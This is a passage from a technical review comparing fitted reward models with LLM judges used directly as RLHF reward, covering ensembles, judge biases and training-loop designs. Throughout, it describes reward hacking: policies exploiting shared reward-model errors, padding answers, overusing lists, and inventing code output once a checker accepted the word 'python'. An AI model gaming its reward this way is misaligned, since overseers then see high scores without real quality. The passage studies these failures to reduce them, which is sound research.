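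The researchers refitted the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and measured success with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summary 73.6% of the time after three stages, compared with 62.9% for standard PPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot improved less, from 66.1% to 69.5%. In the timing test, refitting lengthened the run by only 19%.

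The weights become unstable once the two policies barely overlap. An answer's probability is a product over its tokens, so if each of 100 tokens becomes 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes nearly 14,000 times as likely. A few comparisons then dominate the loss, which lowers the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate. The paper's plots extend to KL divergences of tens of nats. If the logarithms of the probability ratios are normally distributed, a divergence of 1 nat reduces the experiments' 278,496 comparisons to the equivalent of about 5,100, 2 nats to 93, and 3 nats to fewer than two.

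To control this, the researchers capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001, which makes the weights almost equal. No comparison's weight can rise by more than 0.23%, and it falls by a tenth only if the comparison becomes about 10^46 times less likely, which is possible for long answers but extreme. The refitted reward model is therefore probably close to one fitted to the old data without weights.

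At each stage, the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, and most of the improvement seems to come from this change. In single runs on the summarisation task, standard PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without repairing the reward model, which was evidently still useful further from the original policy than the original penalty allowed. Even perfectly stable weights could only emphasise comparisons already in the dataset, so they could not correct errors on kinds of answer that the dataset lacks.

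### Several reward models at once

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Suppose an ordinary answer deserves a 1 and a flawed one a 0. If one of five models gives the flawed answer a 3 and the others give it a 0, its mean score is 0.6 and its minimum is 0, so the ordinary answer wins either way. Because the Bradley–Terry loss fixes only the differences between scores, developers must first put the models on a common scale. Eisenstein and colleagues did this by pushing the two scores in each training pair to sum to roughly zero.

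*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported that cautious ensembles eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, in a setting like that of Gao and colleagues. With PPO, they did so only when combined with a suitable KL penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and found clearer limits. They pretrained five models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two with different pretraining seeds ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles across pretraining seeds therefore worked better than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning. With the largest models, best-of-n summaries beat the starting policy's in 90% of cases using a pretraining-seed ensemble, 87.3% using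 a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% using a single reward model.

The remaining failures were errors that the models shared. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its members. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality, but in training for factual accuracy they became shorter and dropped numbers.

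Cautious scoring cannot catch an error that all the models share, because it detects errors only through disagreement. If the five models give the flawed answer scores between 2.9 and 3.1, the minimum is 2.9 and the penalty for disagreement is tiny. Models fitted to the same comparisons tend to learn the same pattern, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and to extend it in the same way beyond the data. When they do, their agreement shows only that they were trained similarly. Designs that call a judge only when the reward models disagree have the same limitation.

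Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches several small output layers to a shared network and takes the lowest of their scores, while *UMM-RM* (2025) merges several expert sub-networks into one reward model. Sharing more of the network saves computation but probably leads to more shared errors. In the iterated experiments, combining the reward models from different rounds helped little when each model had 70 million parameters, but more when each had 160 million.

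One of Eisenstein and colleagues' checks supports using a judge. They evaluated the trained policies with both a larger reward model fitted to the same preference data and PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data. The PaLM 2 evaluation revealed more reward hacking. A general model can therefore detect some errors that fitted models share, but a policy trained against it might still learn to exploit its errors.

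### The comparison that remains

Premise 3 is too strong. Regular relabelling improves policies, and it is slow mainly because humans do the labelling. If a model labels the new answers instead, developers can refit the reward model as often as their computing budget allows. This is distilled AI feedback with a dataset that grows during training.

Repairing the reward model also needs far fewer judge calls than direct AI feedback. Scoring every summary in a run the size of Lee and colleagues' would take over 900,000 calls. Labelling 15,000 fresh pairs, once in each order, takes 30,000 calls, so three rounds would take 90,000, about a tenth as many.

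However, refitting the reward model only helps if the labeller is good enough. When Lang and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter policy label pairs of its own answers, its choices matched those of their reference annotator only 52% of the time. Refitting on those labels gave a win rate of 46.0%, slightly below the 46.8% without refitting.

Using the judge directly is therefore justified only if it works better than a reward model regularly refitted on the same judge's labels. Having the judge score every answer avoids the delay between refits and the errors of fitting a second network. The judge's own consistent errors affect the policy either way, so both arrangements depend on how accurately the judge evaluates answers unlike those in the original preference data.

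## Is a strong judge more accurate on unfamiliar answers?

Premise 4 contains two claims, that a capable judge is accurate on the policy's new answers and that it stays accurate while a policy trains against its scores. Fixed test sets can test only the first claim. On these sets, strong judges usually beat fitted reward models, but most of their lead comes from problems with a right answer that the judge can work out itself.

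### What counts as unfamiliar

A judge also has a training distribution, but outsiders cannot tell whether a given answer falls inside it. A general language model is trained on a large share of the public web, then on instructions, preference data and problems with checkable answers, and its developers seldom publish a full list of this data.

In the studies below, "out-of-distribution" means unlike the reward model's training data. The same answers may resemble the judge's training data, which may even include the benchmark problems. After thousands of updates, a policy might produce answers that are unlike the judge's training data too, and these tests provide little evidence of how accurate the judge would be on them.

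A judge and a reward model both start from a broadly pretrained language model, but the judge might do better because it hasn't since been refitted to a narrow set of comparisons. If so, it should lead on every subject that those comparisons lack. A judge also reads a written criterion each time it scores an answer, while a reward model's criterion is whatever its labels happened to favour. If the judge leads for that reason, its accuracy should depend heavily on how the criterion is worded. Finally, the judge may be able to solve the problem and compare each answer with its own solution. Its lead should then be largest in mathematics and code, even over a reward model trained on such problems.

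### A reward model against DeepSeek-R1

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, directly compared a reward model with a strong judge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a pairwise reward model on HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of about 7,000 human comparisons. The reward model was right on 79% of 352 held-out pairs from the same set. The judge was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, which they prompted without further training.

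They used two benchmarks. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of answers on chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with three good and three bad answers in different styles, and compares every good answer with every bad one. In its hard comparisons, the bad answer is more attractively presented, for example because it is longer or more neatly formatted.

| Test | Reward model | DeepSeek-R1 | Difference (points) |
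|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 68.0% | 88.1% | +20.1 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 59.5% | 95.7% | +36.2 |
| RM-Bench, code | 54.2% | 87.8% | +33.6 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 67.1% | 76.8% | +9.7 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 91.2% | 92.0% | +0.8 |
| RM-Bench, hard part | 44.9% | 78.9% | +34.0 |
| RewardBench, overall | 87.3% | 92.3% | +5.0 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 73.8% | 85.8% | +12.0 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 90.0% | 96.9% | +6.9 |
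| RewardBench, safety | 89.4% | 91.1% | +1.7 |
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 95.8% | 95.5% | −0.3 |

The overall RM-Bench score is the average of the four subject scores, so mathematics and code account for 87% of the judge's overall lead. The judge has almost no lead in safety and ordinary chat.

On the hard pairs in RM-Bench, the reward model was right less than half the time. Noisier scores on unfamiliar answers would only have lowered its accuracy to about 50%, so style must have consistently pushed it toward the wrong answer. The small training set is not the only cause, because Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, scores 46.6% on the same pairs. Style affects DeepSeek-R1 less, but its accuracy still falls from 94.0% on the easy pairs to 78.9% on the hard ones.

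The pattern across subjects fits the problem-solving explanation. A judge can work through an equation or trace a program, but recognising that an answer helps someone commit a crime takes no calculation. On such answers the reward model did about as well as the judge, even though the labels in HelpSteer2-Preference mainly concern helpfulness. An unfamiliar subject alone therefore did not make the reward model fail.

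The result may also reflect what each model was trained on. DeepSeek trained R1 heavily on mathematics and code, so these subjects were familiar to the judge. Xu and colleagues also found that the reward model was less accurate on test pairs they estimated to be further from its training data. Their comparison cannot separate the explanations, because R1 is also far larger than the reward model and writes out its reasoning before answering.

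### The same model, fitted and prompted

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, removed differences in size and pretraining by starting every scorer from the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One scorer was an ordinary scalar reward model, which gives a number in one pass. Another was the unfitted model, prompted as a judge to set out criteria, discuss the answers and score them. They also trained a generative reward model, which learns by reinforcement learning to reason before writing its scores. In LatentRM, their own design, one copy of the model writes the reasoning and a second, fitted copy reads it and gives the score.

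The training data contained 43,201 prompts with ranked answers from five datasets. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, the researchers measured Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. The unfamiliar data came from RM-Bench and PPE Correctness, a benchmark of difficult prompts with checkable answers.

| Scorer | τ on familiar data | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
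|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Same model, prompted as a judge | 0.497 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Generative reward model | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

Without ties, the scalar model would have ranked 84% of the familiar pairs correctly and the prompted judge 75%. The judge was more accurate on unfamiliar data, as premise 4 predicts, but only by one or two percentage points.

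The judge's small lead on RM-Bench came from mathematics, where it scored 85.0% and the scalar model 71.1%. The scalar model did better on chat, by 71.9% to 69.6%, and on safety, by 94.8% to 90.9%. Without mathematics, the scalar model would have won the benchmark by about two points. It also did better on PPE's instruction-following prompts, by 64.1% to 53.2%.

Mathematics made up 35% of the scalar model's training prompts, and on held-out problems from that dataset the scalar model ranked answers much better than the judge, with a τ of 0.606 against 0.398. This skill did not carry over well to other mathematical answers, whereas the judge's approach of working through the problem did. Problem-solving is therefore the best-supported source of the judge's advantage. The results also give the distributional argument some support, because the scalar model's skill was tied to one dataset. The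 evidence is limited because each method had a single training run, and because the judge saw all the candidate answers together while the scalar model scored each one alone.

LatentRM's results weaken the argument for direct AI feedback. A network fitted to preference labels can also reason before it scores, and LatentRM, which does so, had the highest score in every column. A judge should therefore be compared with a fitted reward model that reasons, at least where developers have the extra compute this requires. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) also notes that a reward model with enough training data from the task can be more accurate than a general model, and cheaper to run.

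Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, found that reasoning helps critics more on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones. A critic predicts how likely the policy is to finish a half-written solution correctly. Its predictions help the training algorithm assign credit to individual steps, but they are not the reward. The researchers trained one kind of critic to give a number in a single pass and another to write out its reasoning first. Reasoning reduced the mean squared error by 20% on problems like those in training. The reduction was 39% under a mild shift, 53% under a moderate one and 49% under the largest, from mathematics to general science.

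Both kinds of critic were fitted networks, so the benefit came from reasoning rather than from leaving the model unfitted. Prompting a strong model, GPT-5, did not work well. Its predictions had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the fitted 8-billion-parameter critic that reasoned, or typical errors of about 36 and 23 percentage points. Shan and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 lacking information about the particular policy's abilities. The reward for a finished answer does not depend on those abilities, so a prompted judge is at less of a disadvantage when scoring one.

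Single-pass scoring has trouble with hard problems, the paper suggests, because the network performs a fixed number of steps in sequence, however wide its layers are, and checking a long calculation may take more. Writing out reasoning adds steps. In the paper's experiments, enlarging the single-pass critic from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters barely reduced its error, while the reasoning critic improved steadily with size. The theory concerns worst cases and rests on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about complexity classes, so it does not establish that any particular reward model will fail.

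A judge that relies on its own solution also repeats that solution's mistakes in its marking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models. A policy from the judge's own family may therefore produce many wrong answers that the judge accepts.

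### What a written criterion adds

A criterion can help a judge a great deal, but how much depends on who writes it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers that are easy to misjudge, for instance because the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long. For each prompt, annotators who had not seen the answers wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no requirements. Some requirements were only implied by the prompt, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to grandparents.

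Judges without a rubric were right on only 40% to 47% of the pairs, no better than scalar reward models. Specialised systems that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%, and human rubrics added a further 27 points. The scores without a rubric are low partly because the researchers deliberately kept pairs on which judge models had reasoned badly. The difference between rubrics is more informative because it was measured with the same judges on the same pairs, and it shows that the judges could apply a good criterion but often failed to produce one themselves.

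The effect of a rubric can be much smaller. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge agreed with human preferences between images 75.9% of the time without a rubric and 79.2% of the time with one it had written.

A judge's accuracy can depend even on the wording of a single question. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested current judges on explanations of why a request had been denied. The researchers could check exactly whether following an explanation would get the request approved. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, three judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings would rank a useful explanation above a useless one only 56% to 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When the judges were asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the figure rose to 97% for GPT-6 Luna and 92% for Gemma-4-31B, but only 67% for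 Qwen3.8-27B.

A strong judge can thus be less accurate than it could be if its question is vague, and better wording does not always make a weaker judge accurate. The importance of wording favours direct AI feedback, because developers can reword a judge's prompt in minutes, while changing an ordinary reward model's criterion requires new labels and retraining. However, they need an independent check to find out which wording works.

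### By whose standard is the judge right?

An answer key shows whether a mathematical answer is correct, but the standard for helpfulness, tone or harm is usually human judgement. A judge's accuracy on these qualities therefore means how often it agrees with people. Since people also disagree with one another, the judge's agreement rate should be reported alongside the rate at which people agree with each other.

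Lee and colleagues made this comparison for their PaLM 2 labeller on summaries. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had people and a judge decide whether chatbot answers broke specific written rules. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two graduate students rated on a five-point scale how strongly answers endorsed such limitations. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 published studies in which people had labelled texts, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

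| Source and task | Measure | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, better summary | Same choice | 78% | 73–77% |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, rule violations | Same label | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* | Identical rating | 80% and 62% | 56% |
| *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, seven more reliable tasks | α | 0.47–0.64 | 0.61 |
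| *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, seven less reliable tasks | α | 0.29–0.44 | 0.28 |

The ranges in the last two rows leave out the oldest model, Mistral-7B, which did worse. The other judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. The comparison for summaries favours the judge, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human labeller was confident, while the human figure is for the dataset in general.

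In the human rights task, GPT-4.1 matched one student's ratings much more often than the other's. A policy trained on its scores would learn a standard closer to that student's, although nobody had decided that student was right.

As models have become stronger, they have improved much more at recognising correct answers than at matching human preferences. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on several benchmarks, including JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and MT-Bench, where experts chose the answer they preferred. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, scored 67%, 75% and 81% on JudgeBench, and 83%, 83% and 84% on MT-Bench. The best judge on JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96% on it and 85% on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so some models might do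 better in normal use.

The MT-Bench percentages leave out pairs that the experts called a tie. Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's κ, which rescales agreement so that chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement is 85%, but its κ is 0.51. They attribute the drop to agreement by chance, but if the three verdicts were equally likely, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.77. The rest of the drop probably comes from the ties. If so, judges are much less reliable on answers of nearly equal quality. These are common in training, where GRPO can turn small differences in score into large advantages.

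### Position, length and style

When two answers are about equally good, their order can decide the verdict. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came within half a percentage point of that, while GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points and Qwen 3 8B by 19. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, which shows that a judge can be very consistent and still biased.

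*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found less position bias in more capable judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the verdicts of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only 12% to 15% for much stronger MiniMax models. Asking the judge in both orders largely removes this bias, and pointwise judging avoids it because the judge scores each answer separately.

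Length bias is harder to remove, and studies disagree about its size. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with extra text and measured a bias of +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where positive means preferring the longer answer. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter answer, at −0.12. The padding test is more relevant to training, because a policy can learn to add padding without adding content, while in ordinary pairs length and content are mixed up. The direction of the bias also varies between judges, so developers have to test the one they plan to use.

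Evidence that judges favour their own style is mixed. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of images and text tended to give their own outputs higher scores. In *Judging the Judges*, judges choosing between Gemini's and Claude's answers did not consistently prefer those from their own model family.

Reward models have these biases too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found biases related to length, flattery, overconfidence, answer order and the styles of particular models. The comparison between a judge and a reward model therefore depends on which biases each has and how large they are.

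Shared errors limit panels of judges, as they do ensembles of reward models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. At that correlation, ten judges give as much information as about 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)), and no panel, however large, would give as much information as five independent judges. The dependence was even stronger among accurate frontier models, including models from different companies.

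### Why consistent bias does more harm than noise

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random errors from consistent ones for tasks with right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge randomly accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one earns a, so the gap between them is 1 − a − b. If both error rates are 20%, the gap shrinks to 0.6, but right answers still earn more. Nothing in an answer triggers these random errors, so the policy can't learn to cause them the way it can learn to cause consistent ones.

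In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this by training small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They could check every answer exactly, and they deliberately added errors to the checker that gave the reward. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. The effect was similar when the checker rejected correct answers written in a particular format, because the models stopped using that format.

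Consistently accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer was earning the full reward by about step 50, and the policy stopped improving. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off below normal. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the policy learned to write Python-like code and make up the output. Accuracy could collapse like this even if the checker had accepted very few wrong answers at the start, and the overall error rate did not predict the outcome.

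In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) kept the total error constant in another arithmetic task and found that rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. They also found that enough random noise can make training collapse, so noise is safer only in limited amounts.

Static accuracy does not show which kind of error a judge makes. Developers choosing a judge need to know which wrong answers it accepts and whether the policy could learn to write more of them.

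### What is lost when no person labels

Human labels have consistent biases too, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can cause them. But people make different kinds of mistakes from language models, so their labels are useful for finding errors that judges share. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and identify common mistakes. Where no answer key or exact check exists, people have to provide these examples.

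Human labels also record disagreement. If half the labellers prefer a blunt answer and half a gentle one, the dataset shows that opinion is divided. A judge that always picks the gentle answer hides this division, and training then makes the policy gentle for everyone. Lee and colleagues warn that in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment, AI labels could pass on biases that training then amplifies. In those fields, they recommend treating the judgements of carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

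Checking a judge takes far fewer human labels than fitting a reward model. Developers need about 450 labelled answers to estimate an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. But a sample that small will probably miss rare flaws, so they have to repeat the check on the policy's latest answers as training proceeds.

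## Putting the judge inside the training loop

Only training runs can show whether a judge produces a better policy than a reward model does, and whether the judge's scores stay accurate as the policy changes.

### One update, step by step

Direct AI feedback keeps the usual reinforcement learning cycle but replaces the reward model with the judge. The training code puts each new answer into a prompt for the judge, converts the judge's output into a numerical score and uses that score to update the policy.

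For summaries, Lee and colleagues told the judge "You are an expert summary rater" and asked for a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). The prompt then gave the Reddit post and the summary, and ended with "SCORE:". The code takes the judge's probabilities for the ten possible ratings, rescales them to add up to 1, and uses them as weights to average the ratings into a final score. Each score takes a single pass through the model because the judge writes no text.

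Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the same post and the judge gives these probabilities:

| Summary | Judge's probabilities | Most likely rating | Weighted score | Reward (−1 to 1) | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6: 10%, 7: 60%, 8: 30% | 7 | 7.2 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| B | 6: 30%, 7: 60%, 8: 10% | 7 | 6.8 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| C | 3: 20%, 4: 50%, 5: 30% | 4 | 4.1 | −0.31 | −1.69 |
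| D | 7: 50%, 8: 40%, 9: 10% | 7 | 7.6 | 0.47 | 0.86 |

If the code used only the most likely rating, A, B and D would tie and the policy could not learn which of them is best. The weighted score separates them, but it also turns small differences in the judge's rating probabilities into training signal, whether or not they reflect quality.

Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older algorithm, and subtracted a second network's prediction from the reward to get the advantage. If the prediction were 0.2, summary D's advantage would be 0.27 and summary C's would be −0.51. Their objective weighted the reward at 0.95 and the KL penalty at 0.05. At the optimum, one extra rating point makes an answer about 68 times as likely relative to the others, and half a point makes it about 8 times as likely. Real training stops before reaching the optimum, but a judge that overrates some habit by half a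 point can still change the policy a great deal.

A judge's verdict can also drive training without reinforcement learning. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which normally fits the policy to stored comparisons. In their version, the current policy writes two answers at each step and the judge compares them in both orders. The policy then takes one DPO step on

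−log σ(β · [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))]),

where y_w is the answer the judge preferred and y_l the other one. The loss falls as the policy raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, measured from the starting policy. The next comparison uses answers from the updated policy, so the comparisons keep up with policy drift.

A comparison tells the policy which answer won but not by how much. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, kept the numerical scores. Their method trains the policy to reproduce its own answers, giving each answer the weight

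(π_ref(y | x) / π_t(y | x))^(α/(α+β)) · exp(A / (α+β)).

Here π_t is the policy that wrote the answer and A is the answer's normalised advantage. The constants α and β set the strength of the penalties for distance from the starting policy and from π_t, respectively. The first factor gives less weight to answers that have become much more common since training began, and the second gives more weight to high-scoring ones.

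He and colleagues capped the weight at 20. With α + β = 0.05, the best setting in their helpfulness test, an answer reaches the cap when its score is only 0.15 standard deviations above average. If the four summaries above were a whole batch at the start of training, A, B and D would each get a weight of 20 and C almost none, so the update would lose most of the detail that the scores were meant to preserve.

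The method still worked well. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a 72-billion-parameter judge. GPT-4-Turbo preferred their method's outputs to the starting policy's in 98% of comparisons on summaries and 93% on helpfulness, while DPO with fresh judge comparisons won 78% and 90%. Methods that used scores needed a third to a fifth as many judgements. But PPO, trained on the same judge's scores, won only 66% on summaries, slightly less than ordinary DPO on stored human comparisons. So the choice of algorithm can matter as much as the source of the feedback.

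### Direct feedback against distilled feedback

Lee and colleagues seem to have been the first to state the staleness argument directly, in a 2023 paper whose conference version appeared in 2024. They also tested it, with human raters evaluating the trained policies.

Their policies all started from versions of PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family. In the main distilled run, the much larger PaLM 2 L labelled the comparisons, and an XS-sized reward model learned from those labels. The researchers used an XS judge in the direct runs to save computation, so they added a distilled run with XS labels for comparison. The table shows how often raters preferred the first policy named.

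| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF over the starting policy | 73% | 61% | 64% |
| Distilled, L labels, over the starting policy | 71% | 59% | 63% |
| Distilled, L labels, over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| Distilled, XS labels, over the starting policy | 68% | 59% | – |
| Direct, XS judge, over the starting policy | 74% | 65% | 66% |
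| Direct over distilled, both XS | 60% | 56% | – |

Distilled AI feedback did about as well as human feedback on both tasks. On a third task, raters found 88% of answers harmless after distilled AI feedback, 76% after RLHF and 64% before either. Direct feedback beat distilled feedback in their only head-to-head test, but part of its lead came from longer summaries, which raters tend to prefer.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate staleness, because the two methods also collected ratings differently. The direct judge rated summaries one at a time, which avoids position bias, whereas the distilled labels came from pairwise choices. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 XS chose the same position both times in 56% of cases. Even after they averaged the two orders, its labels matched human preferences only 62.7% of the time, so the reward model learned from weak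 labels.

The two policies also differed in other ways. The distilled run added the errors of fitting a second network, and its reward model learned from summaries that often came from other models. Those summaries already differed from the policy's own before training began. Guo and colleagues call this an initial shift, to distinguish it from the gradual shift that training causes. Lee and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from using the judge directly and from avoiding staleness, but their experiment cannot separate the two causes.

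The change from pairwise to pointwise judging could explain much of the result. He and colleagues compared the two formats using ten judges on up to three tasks, and pointwise scores agreed with human preferences more often in all 28 comparisons. Qwen2-72B agreed with humans on 75.0% of summary pairs when it scored each summary separately and 71.4% when it chose between them. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers averaged the pairwise judge's accuracy over the two orders in which the summaries could be shown. Combining the verdicts from both orders first would have cancelled some of the position bias.

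In a cleaner test, Guo and colleagues used DPO to train two policies on fresh pairwise comparisons. PaLM 2 L judged the comparisons for one policy. The other policy used the reward model from their distilled run, which had been trained on PaLM 2 L's labels. With Gemini Pro as the evaluator, the policy trained with the reward model won fewer than 30% of comparisons between the two. This is good evidence that distillation loses something, but the loss could come from fitting a much smaller network as well as from policy drift.

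Another of their results shows that avoiding staleness is not enough. When PaLM 2 XS judged the fresh comparisons, the policy trained on them won only 41% of the time against the distilled policy, whose reward model had learned from PaLM 2 L. With PaLM 2 L as the judge instead, it won 82% of the time. The small judge avoided staleness, but its verdicts were worse than those of a fixed reward model trained on better labels.

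This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' results, where direct feedback from an XS judge did at least as well against the starting policy as distilled feedback from PaLM 2 L. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues' XS judge rated summaries one at a time, while Guo and colleagues' judge chose between pairs. This explanation is tentative because the algorithms and evaluators also differed.

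Human raters in Guo and colleagues' study preferred summaries from DPO with fresh feedback from a judge to those from ordinary DPO, which used stored feedback, by 64% to 8%, with the rest tied. Ordinary DPO got sharply worse after about 3,500 updates, while the version with a judge kept improving. But ordinary DPO learned from human labels, so the two methods differed in who labelled the answers as well as in how old the answers were.

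To isolate the effect of staleness, researchers could fit a reward model to the judge's pointwise scores on the starting policy's answers. They could then measure the accuracy of both the judge and the reward model on the policy's answers throughout training. Any gap at the start would come from fitting the reward model, and any later widening would come from the policy's drift.

A judge's prompt is easy to reword, which is useful even if staleness turns out to be a small problem. When Guo and colleagues asked the judge to prefer "helpful and short" answers, the average length of the policy's answers fell from about 120 tokens to about 90. Asking for "helpful and very short" answers reduced it to about 40. Human quality ratings fell from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 with the first prompt and 3.26 with the second, both still above the starting policy's 3.19.

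### How developers use judges now

Developers of leading open models have since adopted the approach. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that in DeepSeek-V4, the policy itself replaces scalar reward models by judging answers against a rubric. Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes its own rubric and ranks answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. According to the paper, neither developer reports how well the judge's scores match the true chance that an answer is good.

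Training directly on a strong judge's scores can also provide an upper benchmark for cheaper methods. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert judge. It treats the performance reached by training directly on the expert's scores as the best attainable, but considers such training impractical for language models.

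Some researchers now train the judge as well as the policy. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, March 2026) describes a two-stage method from Meta. In the first stage, the researchers sample answers from the policy and get labels for them from a stronger model or a program that checks answers. They then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to reason about those answers and score them correctly. In the second stage, this trained judge compares several of the policy's answers at a time, and its scores become the policy's reward.

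Judges trained this way produced better policies than judges that were only prompted, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B. They also beat judges trained on answers from other models. This weakens premise 4, that a capable general judge can handle the policy's answers without having seen any. If fitting the judge to the policy's answers helps, a general judge has its own distribution problem, though perhaps a milder one. Such a judge could also become less accurate as the policy changes, although its reasoning may make it degrade more slowly than a scalar model.

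The method also beat RLHF with a leading scalar reward model. That comparison does not isolate the effect of staleness either, because the judge had 32 billion parameters to the reward model's 8 billion and, unlike the reward model, wrote out its reasoning.

Another experiment in the paper favours general models over narrowly fitted ones. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on problems whose answers are complex mathematical expressions, and used different models to check whether each answer matched the reference. On a set of difficult cases, a specialised 1.5-billion-parameter checker matched human judgements 83% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B did so 95% of the time. The policy's average benchmark score was 13.3 before training, 9.5 after training with the specialised checker, and 31.8 after training with GPT-OSS-120B.

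On a dataset with mostly numerical answers, by contrast, the two checkers gave almost equal results, 29.9 and 30.5. The specialised checker failed only when the answers became more complicated, as one would expect from the out-of-distribution argument. But it was also far smaller, and both checkers were given the reference answer, which makes judging much easier.

### Checking the judge while the policy changes

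Few training experiments record how accurate the judge is on the policy's own answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor did so in November 2026, using mathematics problems with known solutions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 updates, sampling eight answers to each of 32 prompts per update, and logged whether each of the 25,600 answers was correct. The judge-trained runs did not use these logs to compute the reward.

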